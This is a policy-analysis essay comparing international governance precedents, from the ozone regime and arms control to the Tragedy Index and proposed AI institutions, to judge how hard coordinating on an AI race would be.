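The ozone problem had a favourable structure on most counts. Substitutes reduced the gain from cheating, and production was concentrated. The United States used its power to push for regulation, and the regime offered help to developing countries that would otherwise have borne heavy costs. Chemical companies had also publicly committed to stop producing CFCs if scientists showed that they harmed the ozone layer. But governance created some of these conditions. Several important substitutes came onto the market only after the treaty had created demand for them, so scoring ozone in hindsight makes the original problem look easier than it was.

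Climate is harder than ozone in almost every column. *Regime Effectiveness* (2015) calls the effectiveness of the UN climate regime "exceedingly low" and attributes this mainly to the very malign nature of the problem, and partly to the regime's design, because the emissions targets covered too few countries as emissions in the global South grew. Climate looks better than ozone only on shared understanding. Yet negotiators reached the ozone agreement before scientists had fully resolved the uncertainties, while decades of climate science have not produced comparable cuts. These two cases are a reason not to expect too much from a scientific panel for AI, although they do not overturn the statistical finding on knowledge.

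Shared safety standards might be the most benign of the AI problems. If developers only need to agree on how to describe a test or report an incident, each benefits from using the same format as the others, though they may still argue over whose format to adopt. The problem becomes less benign once a standard is burdensome to follow. A test that delays a product by six months gives each company a reason to skip it while its rivals comply, and the problem begins to resemble a race.

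Racing is malign in all three of Underdal's senses. A state that slows down bears the full loss of advantage but shares the safety benefit with everyone. The leader and the follower want different terms because a freeze preserves the leader's position, which was one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan. And if the state that is ahead in chips is also ahead in models and military uses, the two sides have little to trade. The main consolation is that a useful agreement could start with far fewer parties than a climate treaty, because frontier computing power is so concentrated in two countries.

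The main question is how decisive a lead would be. Koremenos and colleagues note that if a first strike could paralyse an opponent, worries about enforcement would outweigh everything else in an arms control agreement. An AI lead that gave permanent dominance would have the same effect. In the formula, T would be very large, and there might be no later rounds in which to punish the cheater. If rivals normally catch up within months, T is smaller and the game continues, which makes cooperation more plausible. Two people who agree on every fact about today's AI industry could therefore give racing very different scores because they disagree about how decisive a lead would be.

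Most governments share an interest in preventing AI misuse, since few want terrorists to have help with weapons. But the commercial benefits of releasing an open-weight model go to the developer and its home country, while the victims of misuse could be anywhere. River pollution is similar, in that the upstream country benefits while countries downstream are harmed. Releasing the model also abruptly increases the number of actors involved. Before release, governments need the cooperation of a few developers, much as they needed that of a few CFC producers. Afterwards, they may have to deal with millions of users, which is more like controlling the wildlife trade.

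Mitchell expects states to use sanctions when all parties are tempted to overuse a shared resource, and rewards when one side causes the harm and another suffers it. AI misuse can be seen as the second kind, an upstream problem, which makes the 1911 fur seal treaty a relevant precedent. Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop harvesting fur seals, and the treaty was effective for a time, though the regime later collapsed. A search for precedents involving similar technology would miss this treaty, but it raises the question of whether countries worried about AI misuse should pay developers to keep dangerous models closed. The comparison is limited because a model's release can't be undone, while a seal population can recover once hunting stops.

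### How far the evidence carries over

The evidence may not transfer well to AI. Apart from satellites and nuclear non-proliferation, the regimes in the two databases all concern the environment or natural resources. Breitmeier and colleagues acknowledge that models based on collective action work fairly well for the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights. Racing in AI probably resembles arms control more, and researchers have collected separate data on that. The databases also cover binding agreements between states, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Breitmeier and colleagues want to add private and transnational governance to future databases, which would help.

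The samples are also small. Some of the Oslo-Seattle regressions used only 26 or 27 cases, and several cases came from the same regime. The researchers describe such results as clues for further work, not general recipes. Their main defence is that they used three methods on two databases and put most trust in findings that held up across them. That is reasonable, although the databases are not fully independent, since both include ozone, whaling, endangered species, oil pollution and European air pollution. A claim like "poor understanding makes cooperation harder" probably still holds for AI, but it would be a mistake to tell a government that its chance of success on racing is 11 per cent.

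The most troubling gap for AI is that both databases contain only regimes that exist. If the most malign problems prevent states from agreeing on anything, they never enter the data. The malign problems that remain had something else in their favour, such as a powerful actor pushing for agreement or a scare that states shared. This could be one reason malignancy alone has such a modest effect in the Oslo-Seattle results. The missing cases matter most for racing, where states have yet to create a regime.

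Researchers have only partial answers to this. Newer databases aim to cover every environmental treaty, but they still miss talks that produced no text. Mitchell's tuna comparison does not fill the gap either, because it excludes the two agreements that never entered into force and relies on the other six. Mitchell and colleagues also point to computer simulations of institutions that do not exist yet. A simulation could explore whether a small club of AI powers would hold together, but someone would have to estimate the gain from breaking away, and people who disagree about racing disagree most about that estimate.

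## Testing dimensions against outcomes: dual-use technology and arms control

Arms control is a closer precedent for an AI race than the environmental regimes are. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe derive two dimensions from a theory of why states struggle to limit weapons, then check them against the history of 24 technologies. An earlier comparison, *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), examined how technical characteristics affected the governance of nuclear, biological and information technology, but three cases are too few to test an explanation.

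### Detection, disclosure and four zones

Vermeer's table records "dual use" as yes or no. Vaynman and Volpe think this leaves out too much, because nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses. Armoured vehicles and nuclear technology would both get a yes, although inspecting them raises quite different problems.

The theory builds on a trade-off that Vaynman and Andrew Coe described earlier. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but that access can expose secrets that would help an enemy in a war. In simplified form, a verified agreement is possible only when n ≤ t, where n is the least access that would reassure one side and t is the most that the other side will tolerate.

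Negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963 came close to putting numbers on n and t. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped where seismometers could not tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also have created chances to spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical estimates.

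Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors need more access. Vaynman and Volpe score it low when the military and civilian versions look alike, share a development process, appear in similar places, and take little time to convert from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

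Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, each inspection reveals more, so t falls. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones could also learn about the country's surveillance drones, its capacity to build more in wartime, and the power systems in its commercial models. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. The integration score also includes cost, because cheap technologies tend to spread into more uses.

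Together the two dimensions produce four zones:

| Zone | Distinguishable? | Integrated? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | Few obstacles and the best prospects for agreement |
| Detection constraint | No | No | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | Modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
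| Dead zone | No | Yes | Hardly any acceptable way to verify, so agreements fail |

These predictions hold other things equal. Rivals may still refuse to limit an easily verified weapon because they want more of it.

### Results from 29 episodes

To avoid picking convenient examples, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used in the modern era as a distinct weapon or weapons platform. They drew candidates from earlier studies, then checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. They left out components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity and stealth, support functions such as communications and cryptography, and methods of production. A codebook sets out the scoring criteria. Five of the 24 technologies changed enough over time to need two sets of scores,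 which makes 29 episodes.

For each episode, the paper examines whether states reached an agreement, how they verified it, and whether worries about detection or disclosure shaped the talks. It then rates how well the history supported the theory. The last column below tallies the outcomes described in the paper, which gives no totals.

| Zone | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate | Neutral | Episodes with any agreement |
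|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 23 | 1 | 5 | 22 |

No episode counts against the theory, and five are neutral. In three of these, victors imposed limits on defeated countries' airships, railcars and torpedoes. In the other two, which involved early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, arms control was unattractive for other reasons.

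In the disclosure zone, states mostly verified agreements as the theory implies. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because heavy guns and armour were hard to mistake for anything civilian. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but restricted when and where inspectors could look.

In the dead zone, states considered limits on cyber weapons, recent drones and weapons in space, but agreed to none once these technologies met the zone's conditions. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe count it as moderate support for their hypothesis that agreements in this zone would be doomed, because it failed on verification. A sceptic could count it as evidence against the hypothesis, since most of the world's governments signed the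 convention.

### Rockets and satellites change zone

The technologies that changed zone are better evidence than the totals, because a before-and-after comparison holds more of the circumstances constant.

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites, but according to a 1962 intelligence estimate, the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. Washington therefore asked to inspect both space and missile sites. Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

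By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had diverged. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, but they still burned liquid fuel and stood above ground at well-known sites. Military planners had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts easily distinguished the two, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) then produced limits on long-range missiles.

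The two arsenals had also become closer to equal, the Cuban Missile Crisis had given both sides a reason to reduce the danger, and reconnaissance satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that these changes made agreement more attractive or easier to monitor, but reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the new clarity to physical differences between the rockets and their sites, not to better cameras. This is good evidence that distinguishability mattered, although it can't show that SALT would have failed without it.

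Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what each was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons in orbit but included no provision for verification, because American officials believed they could spot a violation themselves.

During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Meanwhile, armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites, so inspections would have exposed far more about their activities. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the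 disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement.

The worsening relationship between the superpowers, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, cannot easily explain these failures, because the same two governments reached agreements on missiles around the same time. The anti-satellite talks had stalled before the invasion, and in June of that year the two governments had signed a second SALT agreement on missiles. In 1987, while another round of talks on anti-satellite weapons was failing, they agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, with intrusive inspections.

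In the remaining three changes, firearms became easier to distinguish around 1840, biotechnology entered the dead zone around 1953, and drones entered it around 2006. In all, three of the five technologies that changed ended up in the dead zone. A matrix with one score per precedent would not show any of these shifts.

### Why states let nuclear inspectors in

Nuclear inspections work even though civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear technology a low score for distinguishability. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and a weapons programme can look like a civilian one until its last stages. An American official argued in 1967 that satellites and spies could often locate nuclear facilities, but that usually only inspectors could find out what went on inside them.

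States could accept those inspectors because nuclear technology has low integration. It has few military and civilian uses, and governments tend to isolate it for safety and security. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because this gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

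The Non-Proliferation Treaty also kept the task narrow, since it banned weapons but let states keep producing fissile material under inspection. Technology only partly explains the outcome, because the superpowers wanted to stop the spread of the bomb and pressured other states to join. But the case shows a weakness in the usual AI matrix, which has a single column for verifiability. That column combines how much inspectors need to see with how much harm their access would do. Inspectors need to see a lot of nuclear technology, but their access does fairly little harm.

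### How much the scores prove

Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies, described the outcomes and judged how well the two matched. The codebook limits their discretion, but they knew which talks had failed when they applied it, and they decided case by case how to weigh attributes that conflicted. No independent team appears to have rescored the episodes. This problem affects the rocket and space cases least because officials recorded their difficulties at the time, before anyone had proposed the theory.

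Chemical technology and biotechnology after 1953 have identical scores, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet chemical technology is in the detection zone and biotechnology is in the dead zone. The article attributes the difference to chemical weapons' niche military role, but biological weapons had a niche role too. Each placement also suits the theory, since the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections and the biological convention has none. If chemical technology were in the dead zone, the chemical convention's inspection system, one of the most thorough ever built, would count against the prediction for that zone.

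The prediction for the middle zones is also hard to contradict. The failure of the missile freeze and the success of nuclear inspections both count as strong support for the same hypothesis, because "modest prospects" is compatible with either. Those cases really test whether detection problems shaped the negotiations. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone, but it is not clear that any government wanted to limit them. The outcome column records no agreement and, unlike for cyber weapons, drones and space, no consideration of one.

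In a simple tally, distinguishability predicts agreement much better than integration does. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes with distinguishable technology but in only four of the 11 with indistinguishable technology. In three of the 18, the agreement was imposed on defeated powers, and the 18 are not fully independent, since a single treaty can cover both aircraft and armoured vehicles. Among the indistinguishable technologies, states reached agreements in three of six niche episodes and one of five integrated ones. Reclassifying chemical technology as integrated changes those figures to two of five and two of six, and the difference nearly disappears.

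Integration explains how states verify agreements better than it explains whether they reach them. It is consistent with intrusive nuclear inspections and more limited inspections for conventional weapons, and American officials cited the danger of disclosure in the anti-satellite talks. The evidence for an outright dead zone is weaker, and the forecast for AI depends on that zone existing.

### Where AI falls

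Vaynman and Volpe predict that controls on AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI, because any sign of its purpose will lie deep in the source code. They also expect it to be highly integrated, because so many weapons and products will use it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports the point about distinguishability, since methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

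But AI might not belong in the data under the study's own rules. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) calls AI an enabling technology. So do Vaynman and Volpe in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they compare it to electricity, which their study excluded. They left out enabling technologies to keep the test fair, because most would have landed in the dead zone with no agreements. That would have looked like support for the theory, even though states had little to gain from limiting them. If an AI race is as dangerous as many people fear, states have a lot to gain from restraint, so AI differs from the excluded technologies as well as from the 24 in the study. The mechanism could still apply to AI, because inspectors who read a model's code would learn secrets whether or not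 the model counts as a weapon. But the study's 23 strong results are not evidence that it does.

CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), which summarises a talk Vaynman and Volpe gave that year, still puts AI models in the dead zone but suggests asking instead how AI will change existing weapons, which are easier to govern. In the chapter, they expect AI to further blur the line between military and civilian technology. For example, a crewless warship needs no living quarters and could pass for a cargo vessel. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems recognisable, perhaps by requiring separate hardware or a verifiable watermark. They cite missile silos as a precedent for using policy to make a technology easier to distinguish.

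Hardened silos protected the missiles inside them, so each side had a military reason to keep building something recognisable. The precedent is less useful for watermarks, which offer no such benefit to the state that adds them and which a cheating state could leave out. Separate military hardware is more promising, since armed forces may want isolated networks for their own security.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same two dimensions to a narrower case and reaches a different answer. It agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but scores the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, as distinguishable and not integrated. It argues that such a project would need the largest data centres, which rivals could see, and that no economy can depend on a system that does not yet exist.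 The paper acknowledges that training spread across many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would weaken this argument.

Daley places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training cluster is a visible industrial installation, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. This mixed use is a serious objection to the low integration score in *The Manhattan Trap*, because inspectors would visit the data centre rather than the future superintelligence. States could reduce the problem by keeping training clusters separate from military computing, as that paper suggests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines ways to check compliance without exposing confidential information.

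Scoring computing facilities is closer to how Vaynman and Volpe handled the nuclear case, where the unit of analysis was the capacity to produce fissile material. Inspectors could count chips much as they count uranium, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to detect violations from limited access to software, so counting chips would only partly verify compliance.

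AI may also change the trade-off. The theory holds monitoring ability constant, but Daley points out that better analysis helps both inspectors and spies. In the inequality, n falls because inspectors can detect a banned training run from less data, and t falls because the same data reveals more about a country's laboratories and computing reserves. A government must also consider what a rival might infer from stored records with future AI. If t falls faster than n, better analysis leaves less room for an agreement.

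The value of t also depends on how decisive states expect an AI lead to be, and scholars disagree about this. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and argues that the resulting danger of war or loss of control should make states accept considerable risk to their secrets. Daley thinks a durable advantage would give the leader little reason to join an agreement, since monitoring would warn its rivals. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach milestones at nearly the same time, so they doubt that a first mover could use its lead to reshape the international order.

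For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. Péczeli (2024) similarly wants arms control to manage competition in emerging technologies, not to limit their development. The drawback is that others can respond only after the harm has happened, and for AI even that may be difficult. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, killing 168 people according to Iranian authorities. They cite a Military Times investigation that attributed the strike to a targeting failure in which an AI-driven intelligence system processed outdated data that still classified the site as military. The destruction was visible, but an outside inspector would need the military's targeting records to confirm what the AI contributed, and those records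 are among the secrets states are least willing to disclose.

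## Reducing the comparison to one score: the Tragedy Index

Vaynman and Volpe gave chemical technology and biotechnology the same grades but put them in different zones. A fixed formula would have prevented this, because the same grades always produce the same result. A formula also makes the analyst write down every grade and explain how the grades combine. The technologies can then be ranked, and anyone who disputes a grade can change it and recalculate.

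The classic case for a single number comes from development economics. In 1989, Mahbub ul Haq asked the economist Amartya Sen to help design a measure of welfare for a new United Nations report. Haq wanted one number that would go beyond gross national product (GNP), and Sen objected that a single number would be very vulgar. In Sen's account, published by the IMF (2004), Haq replied that he wanted something "just as vulgar as GNP except it is better". The Human Development Index they produced became the most widely accepted measure of its kind. Sen calls it "a kind of appetizer" in Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*, and he never meant it to replace the report's many tables.

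The UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation of the Human Development Index. Each country gets a score between 0 and 1 for health, education and income, and the index is their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Benin's scores of 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550 give 0.515. Until 2010 the index used an ordinary average. According to Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the change was meant to stop treating the three dimensions as perfect substitutes.

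Statisticians still disagree about whether to combine indicators into a single score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes one camp that values a single score because it attracts policymakers' attention, and another that would leave the indicators separate because any choice of weights is arbitrary. The handbook takes neither side, but warns that an index built on soft data can mislead even if the statistical method is excellent. That warning applies to AI because a score for AI governance has to start from somebody's judgement, whereas the Human Development Index starts from measurements such as life expectancy.

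### Five conditions and four grades

Ali Dasdan proposes such a score, the Tragedy Index, in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, last revised in November 2026. The paper is about situations in which people each act sensibly on their own but end up with a result they all dislike. Ice hockey players faced a mild version until league rules solved it. A player could see better and was more comfortable without a helmet, but everyone would have been a little safer if all had worn one.

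Dasdan calls holding back "cooperating" and pressing ahead "defecting", and grades five conditions. The last two columns of the table below describe the ends of the scale. The first two rows use Dasdan's own cases.

| Condition | In plain words | Low | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: many actors | Several parties decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone | A few nuclear-armed states | All of a bank's depositors |
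| C2: harm to others | One party's defection hurts the rest | A player skips a helmet | States arm against threats they expect from one another |
| C3: incentive to defect | Defecting pays | It brings a modest advantage | Holding back means permanent defeat |
| C4: collective loss | Everyone would be better off if all cooperated | Slightly better off | They would avoid an irreversible catastrophe |
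| C5: enforcement difficulty | Obstacles prevent a binding agreement | An authority could enforce rules if someone set it up | Basic technical barriers, and no world authority |

Low counts as 10, Medium as 100, High as 1,000 and Extreme as 10,000. Dasdan uses powers of ten because an extreme condition seems far more intense than a low one, not just a few times more, but admits that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The index is the geometric mean of the five numbers:

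ι = (C1 × C2 × C3 × C4 × C5)^(1/5)

AI's grades are High, High, Extreme, Extreme and Extreme. Multiplying 1,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 gives 10^18, and the fifth root of that is 10^3.6, or about 3,981. A quicker way is to number the grades from 1 to 4, take their average and raise ten to that power. Raising one grade by a step multiplies the index by about 1.58.

With an ordinary average, a single Extreme grade would dominate the result. One Extreme and four Lows would score about 2,000, compared with 100 for five Mediums. The geometric mean lowers the first score to about 40 and leaves the second at 100. Dasdan prefers it because a single extreme condition should not outweigh moderate trouble on all five. An absent condition scores zero, which makes the whole index zero.

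### The ten domains

| Domain | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance (transformative AI) | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| Security (nuclear-age rivalry) | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | Extreme | High | High | Medium | High | 1,000 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Antibiotic resistance | Extreme | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 398 |
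| Productivity (firms expand output instead of cutting hours) | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 251 |
| Space debris | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 158 |
| Commons (shared pasture) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 100 |
| Public goods | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 40 |
| Hockey helmets | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | 16 |

AI scores about four times as high as the next three domains, but that ratio depends on the coding in powers of ten. The difference in average grade is 0.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. An earlier version of the paper described AI as harder by orders of magnitude and labelled every score above 1,000 an "Existential/Terminal Threat". The current label is "very high composite intensity", which better describes what the formula calculates.

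AI scores higher than climate change because it is graded two steps higher on the incentive to defect and one step higher on enforcement. It scores higher than nuclear rivalry because it is graded two steps higher on the number of actors and one step higher on both incentive and enforcement, although it is one step lower on harm to others.

The count of actors is open to question. Dasdan counts every developer, deployer and state, not just the few frontier laboratories, and calls this a grading choice. This broad count suits misuse of widely available models better than a race between leading powers, where only a few parties matter.

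Enforcement matters in both comparisons. Dasdan grades it Extreme because nobody has the authority to enforce a global rule, developers can copy model weights and hide training runs, and people may not recognise a dangerous capability until it exists. Chatham House (2026) gives some independent support, finding that institutions lack enforcement power and technical capacity, and that allies and rivals disagree over basic facts. But it also expects that an AI crisis could briefly make cooperation possible, so at least some of the obstacles are political and could change. Dasdan also concedes, when comparing AI with weapons, that large-scale computing is partly observable, so enforcement for frontier training runs seems closer to High, the grade for nuclear weapons and climate. Extreme is easier to defend for models that anyone can already download.

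### The milder profile

The score of 3,981 is for systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence. Dasdan assumes that such systems, if not made safe enough, would endanger everyone, including their developers. Without that assumption, a country or company that expected to win might prefer racing to making a deal.

Dasdan offers a second profile, with four Highs and an Extreme, for today's competition or for a future in which actors discount the existential risk. In this profile, competitive pressure is severe, losses are large but recoverable, and several competitors survive when one pulls ahead. Enforcement stays Extreme because the technical barriers to verification have not changed. The average grade is 3.2, which gives an index of about 1,585, still higher than climate change's score.

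An earlier version gave the same profile a score of about 1,000 and called it similar to climate change and bank runs. Anyone could have caught this error by adding up the five grades, which is a small advantage of publishing the formula. A verbal judgement that today's AI race is "about as hard as climate change" would have been much harder to correct.

### Stakes are not the same as difficulty

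A larger collective loss raises the index, but it can also make cooperation easier to sustain. Dasdan acknowledges this, and it follows from the mathematics in the same paper. The setting is the repeated game described earlier, with the same payoffs R (all comply), P (all cheat) and T (cheating alone), except that cheating may go unnoticed. Let ψ be the chance of detecting a cheat in any round, with no false alarms. Dasdan first compares the gain from cheating with the value of cooperation:

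τ = (T − R) / (R − P)

Cooperation then holds only if the discount factor is at least τ / (τ + ψ). With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5 again, τ is 1, and certain detection (ψ = 1) gives the same threshold as before, 0.5. If inspectors catch only one cheat in four (ψ = 0.25), the threshold rises to 0.8, so only patient states will cooperate when verification is weak.

Now suppose that an unrestrained race would be much worse for everyone, so P falls from 1 to −7. The value of cooperation rises from 2 to 10, τ drops to 0.2, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.44. Fear of such a race helps hold the agreement together, as long as the parties recognise the danger and can punish a cheat in later rounds. The index rises, however, because a worse outcome for everyone earns a higher grade on C4.

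Because the index includes collective loss, it mixes how much is at stake with how hard agreement would be. Collective loss doesn't explain AI's lead over climate change or nuclear weapons, since all three are graded Extreme on it. The separate grades for incentive and enforcement would be more useful for predicting cooperation.

The incentive grade has a similar problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, while in a bank run, depositors do better by withdrawing only if they expect others to withdraw. A bank run is easier to solve in principle, because confidence alone could prevent it. The index rates the incentive to defect when others defect, which is present in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. Dasdan considers it an open question which kind of problem the AI race is, and cites a model by Abraham and colleagues in which the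 answer depends on the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* treats a race to superintelligence as a problem of trust.

### AI against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Dasdan separately compares AI with three kinds of weapons on eight dimensions. This comparison has words in its cells and no total.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
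| Convergence of military and economic motives | Mainly military, with a large civilian industry | Mainly military, with civilian power | Both |
| Separating civilian from military use | Limited | Limited, though enrichment is partly observable | Inseparable |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Observable materials | Difficult, though large-scale computing is partly observable |
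| Cost to reputation | High (taboo) | Mixed | Low (prestige) |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and use |
| Time to reach agreement | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

Dasdan judges AI less favourable for coordination on most of the eight features. The most important barrier, in Dasdan's account, is that a government could not restrict military AI without also restricting economic AI and greatly reducing productivity. Reputation also works differently, since a state that builds chemical weapons risks disgrace, while one that leads in AI gains prestige and may look weak if it holds back.

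The count of dimensions probably overstates the case. The first three rows all depend heavily on AI's combination of military and economic uses, so one fact counts against AI three times. AI does better than chemical and biological weapons on barriers to entry, at least at the frontier, and is not clearly worse than biological weapons on verification. The row on time compares treaty dates with a guess, because the period for AI, from credible evidence of danger to deployment, has not yet ended. For chemical weapons, large-scale use in war began in 1915 and the comprehensive ban came in 1993.

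States also achieved substantial coordination on all three weapons, so finding that AI is less favourable than these successes doesn't show that it resembles the failures. To show that, the comparison would need cases such as cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe included.

### What the grades rest on

The fifty grades in the ten-domain table are one person's assessments, based on published accounts of each case. Dasdan describes the scale, the equal weights and the geometric mean as modelling choices, and other choices could change the ranking. The scores do not measure the probability that coordination will fail or how long a failure would last, and no one has shown that they match actual outcomes. Bank runs have the same score as climate change, yet deposit insurance removes insured depositors' reason to run. The grades describe each problem without its remedy, so a problem with a simple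 solution can still have a high score.

Dasdan suggests testing the index on historical cases such as the Montreal Protocol and the nuclear test bans. The regime databases already offer something similar for problem structure, although malignancy alone was only modestly linked to failure in them. Dasdan also names developments that would count against the analysis of AI. If the major developers voluntarily paused for at least a year, and outsiders could verify it, that would suggest that the incentives are weaker than the paper assumes or that cooperation can survive them. A global cap on computing power that held without cheating would show that the enforcement grade was too high.

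The paper's theorems are better supported. Dasdan has published computer-checked proofs of the theorems and the index arithmetic, written in Lean and Dafny. The main theorem is that if defecting is always the better choice for each player, and everyone would prefer universal cooperation, then universal defection is the only stable outcome of a single round. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the reverse also held in every game. The current version gives a two-player counterexample and limits the reverse claim to identical players.

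Dasdan had to confirm by reading that the formal statements match the paper's text. A computer cannot check the grades by formal proof either. Lean can verify that two Highs and three Extremes give a score of 3,981, but it could verify the score for any other five grades just as easily. Judging whether limits on AI are harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons requires evidence about chips, inspections and governments, which a proof about the formula cannot provide.

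## Borrowing functions from several precedents: partial fits and regime complexes

The grades in the Tragedy Index suggest that AI is hard to govern, but they don't show what kind of institution to build. One way to choose is to list the jobs that need doing, such as assessing the science, setting standards, inspecting, widening access and doing joint research, and look for a precedent for each. Each job depends on only a few of AI's features. Inspection depends heavily on the size and number of data centres, for example, but a scientific panel can work even if no one can count chips, as long as it has evidence and experts whom governments trust.

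AI might be a poor match for climate change overall and still need something like the IPCC. Borrowing functions lets one kind of AI have several models at once, whereas Vermeer's conditional verdicts give each kind its own model. Borrowing assumes that a function will keep working outside its original regime, which is often doubtful.

### Eight functions and four institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight functions for international AI bodies and groups them into four possible institutions, each with its own precedents. Four of the functions concern research and its spread: safety research, agreement on risks and opportunities, development of frontier AI, and access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

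| Institution | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus | IPCC | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Widen access | Gavi, IAEA fuel bank | Spreading dangerous systems; weak local infrastructure |
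| AI Safety Project | Joint technical research | CERN, the fusion project ITER | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from developers |

The last column shows where each precedent stops fitting. For a recent IPCC climate assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found little comparable research on advanced AI and warned that an AI panel would lack an established discipline to shield it from political interests. Unlike CERN's physicists, who study particles that nobody owns, AI safety researchers need access to models that companies guard as trade secrets.

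Monitoring also covers several functions with different precedents. Under the Paris Agreement, states report on themselves. FATF and ICAO go further and check whether national authorities have adopted good rules. IAEA inspectors visit the facilities. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, so a state that rejects an "IAEA for AI" might still accept a "FATF for AI". They don't claim that their grouping is the best, and they note that a single body could combine several roles.

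Later proposals have added to the list. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) adds dispute settlement from the World Trade Organization (WTO), rapid response from the World Health Organization, and accident investigation from aviation and shipping. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production, as a model for urgent work.

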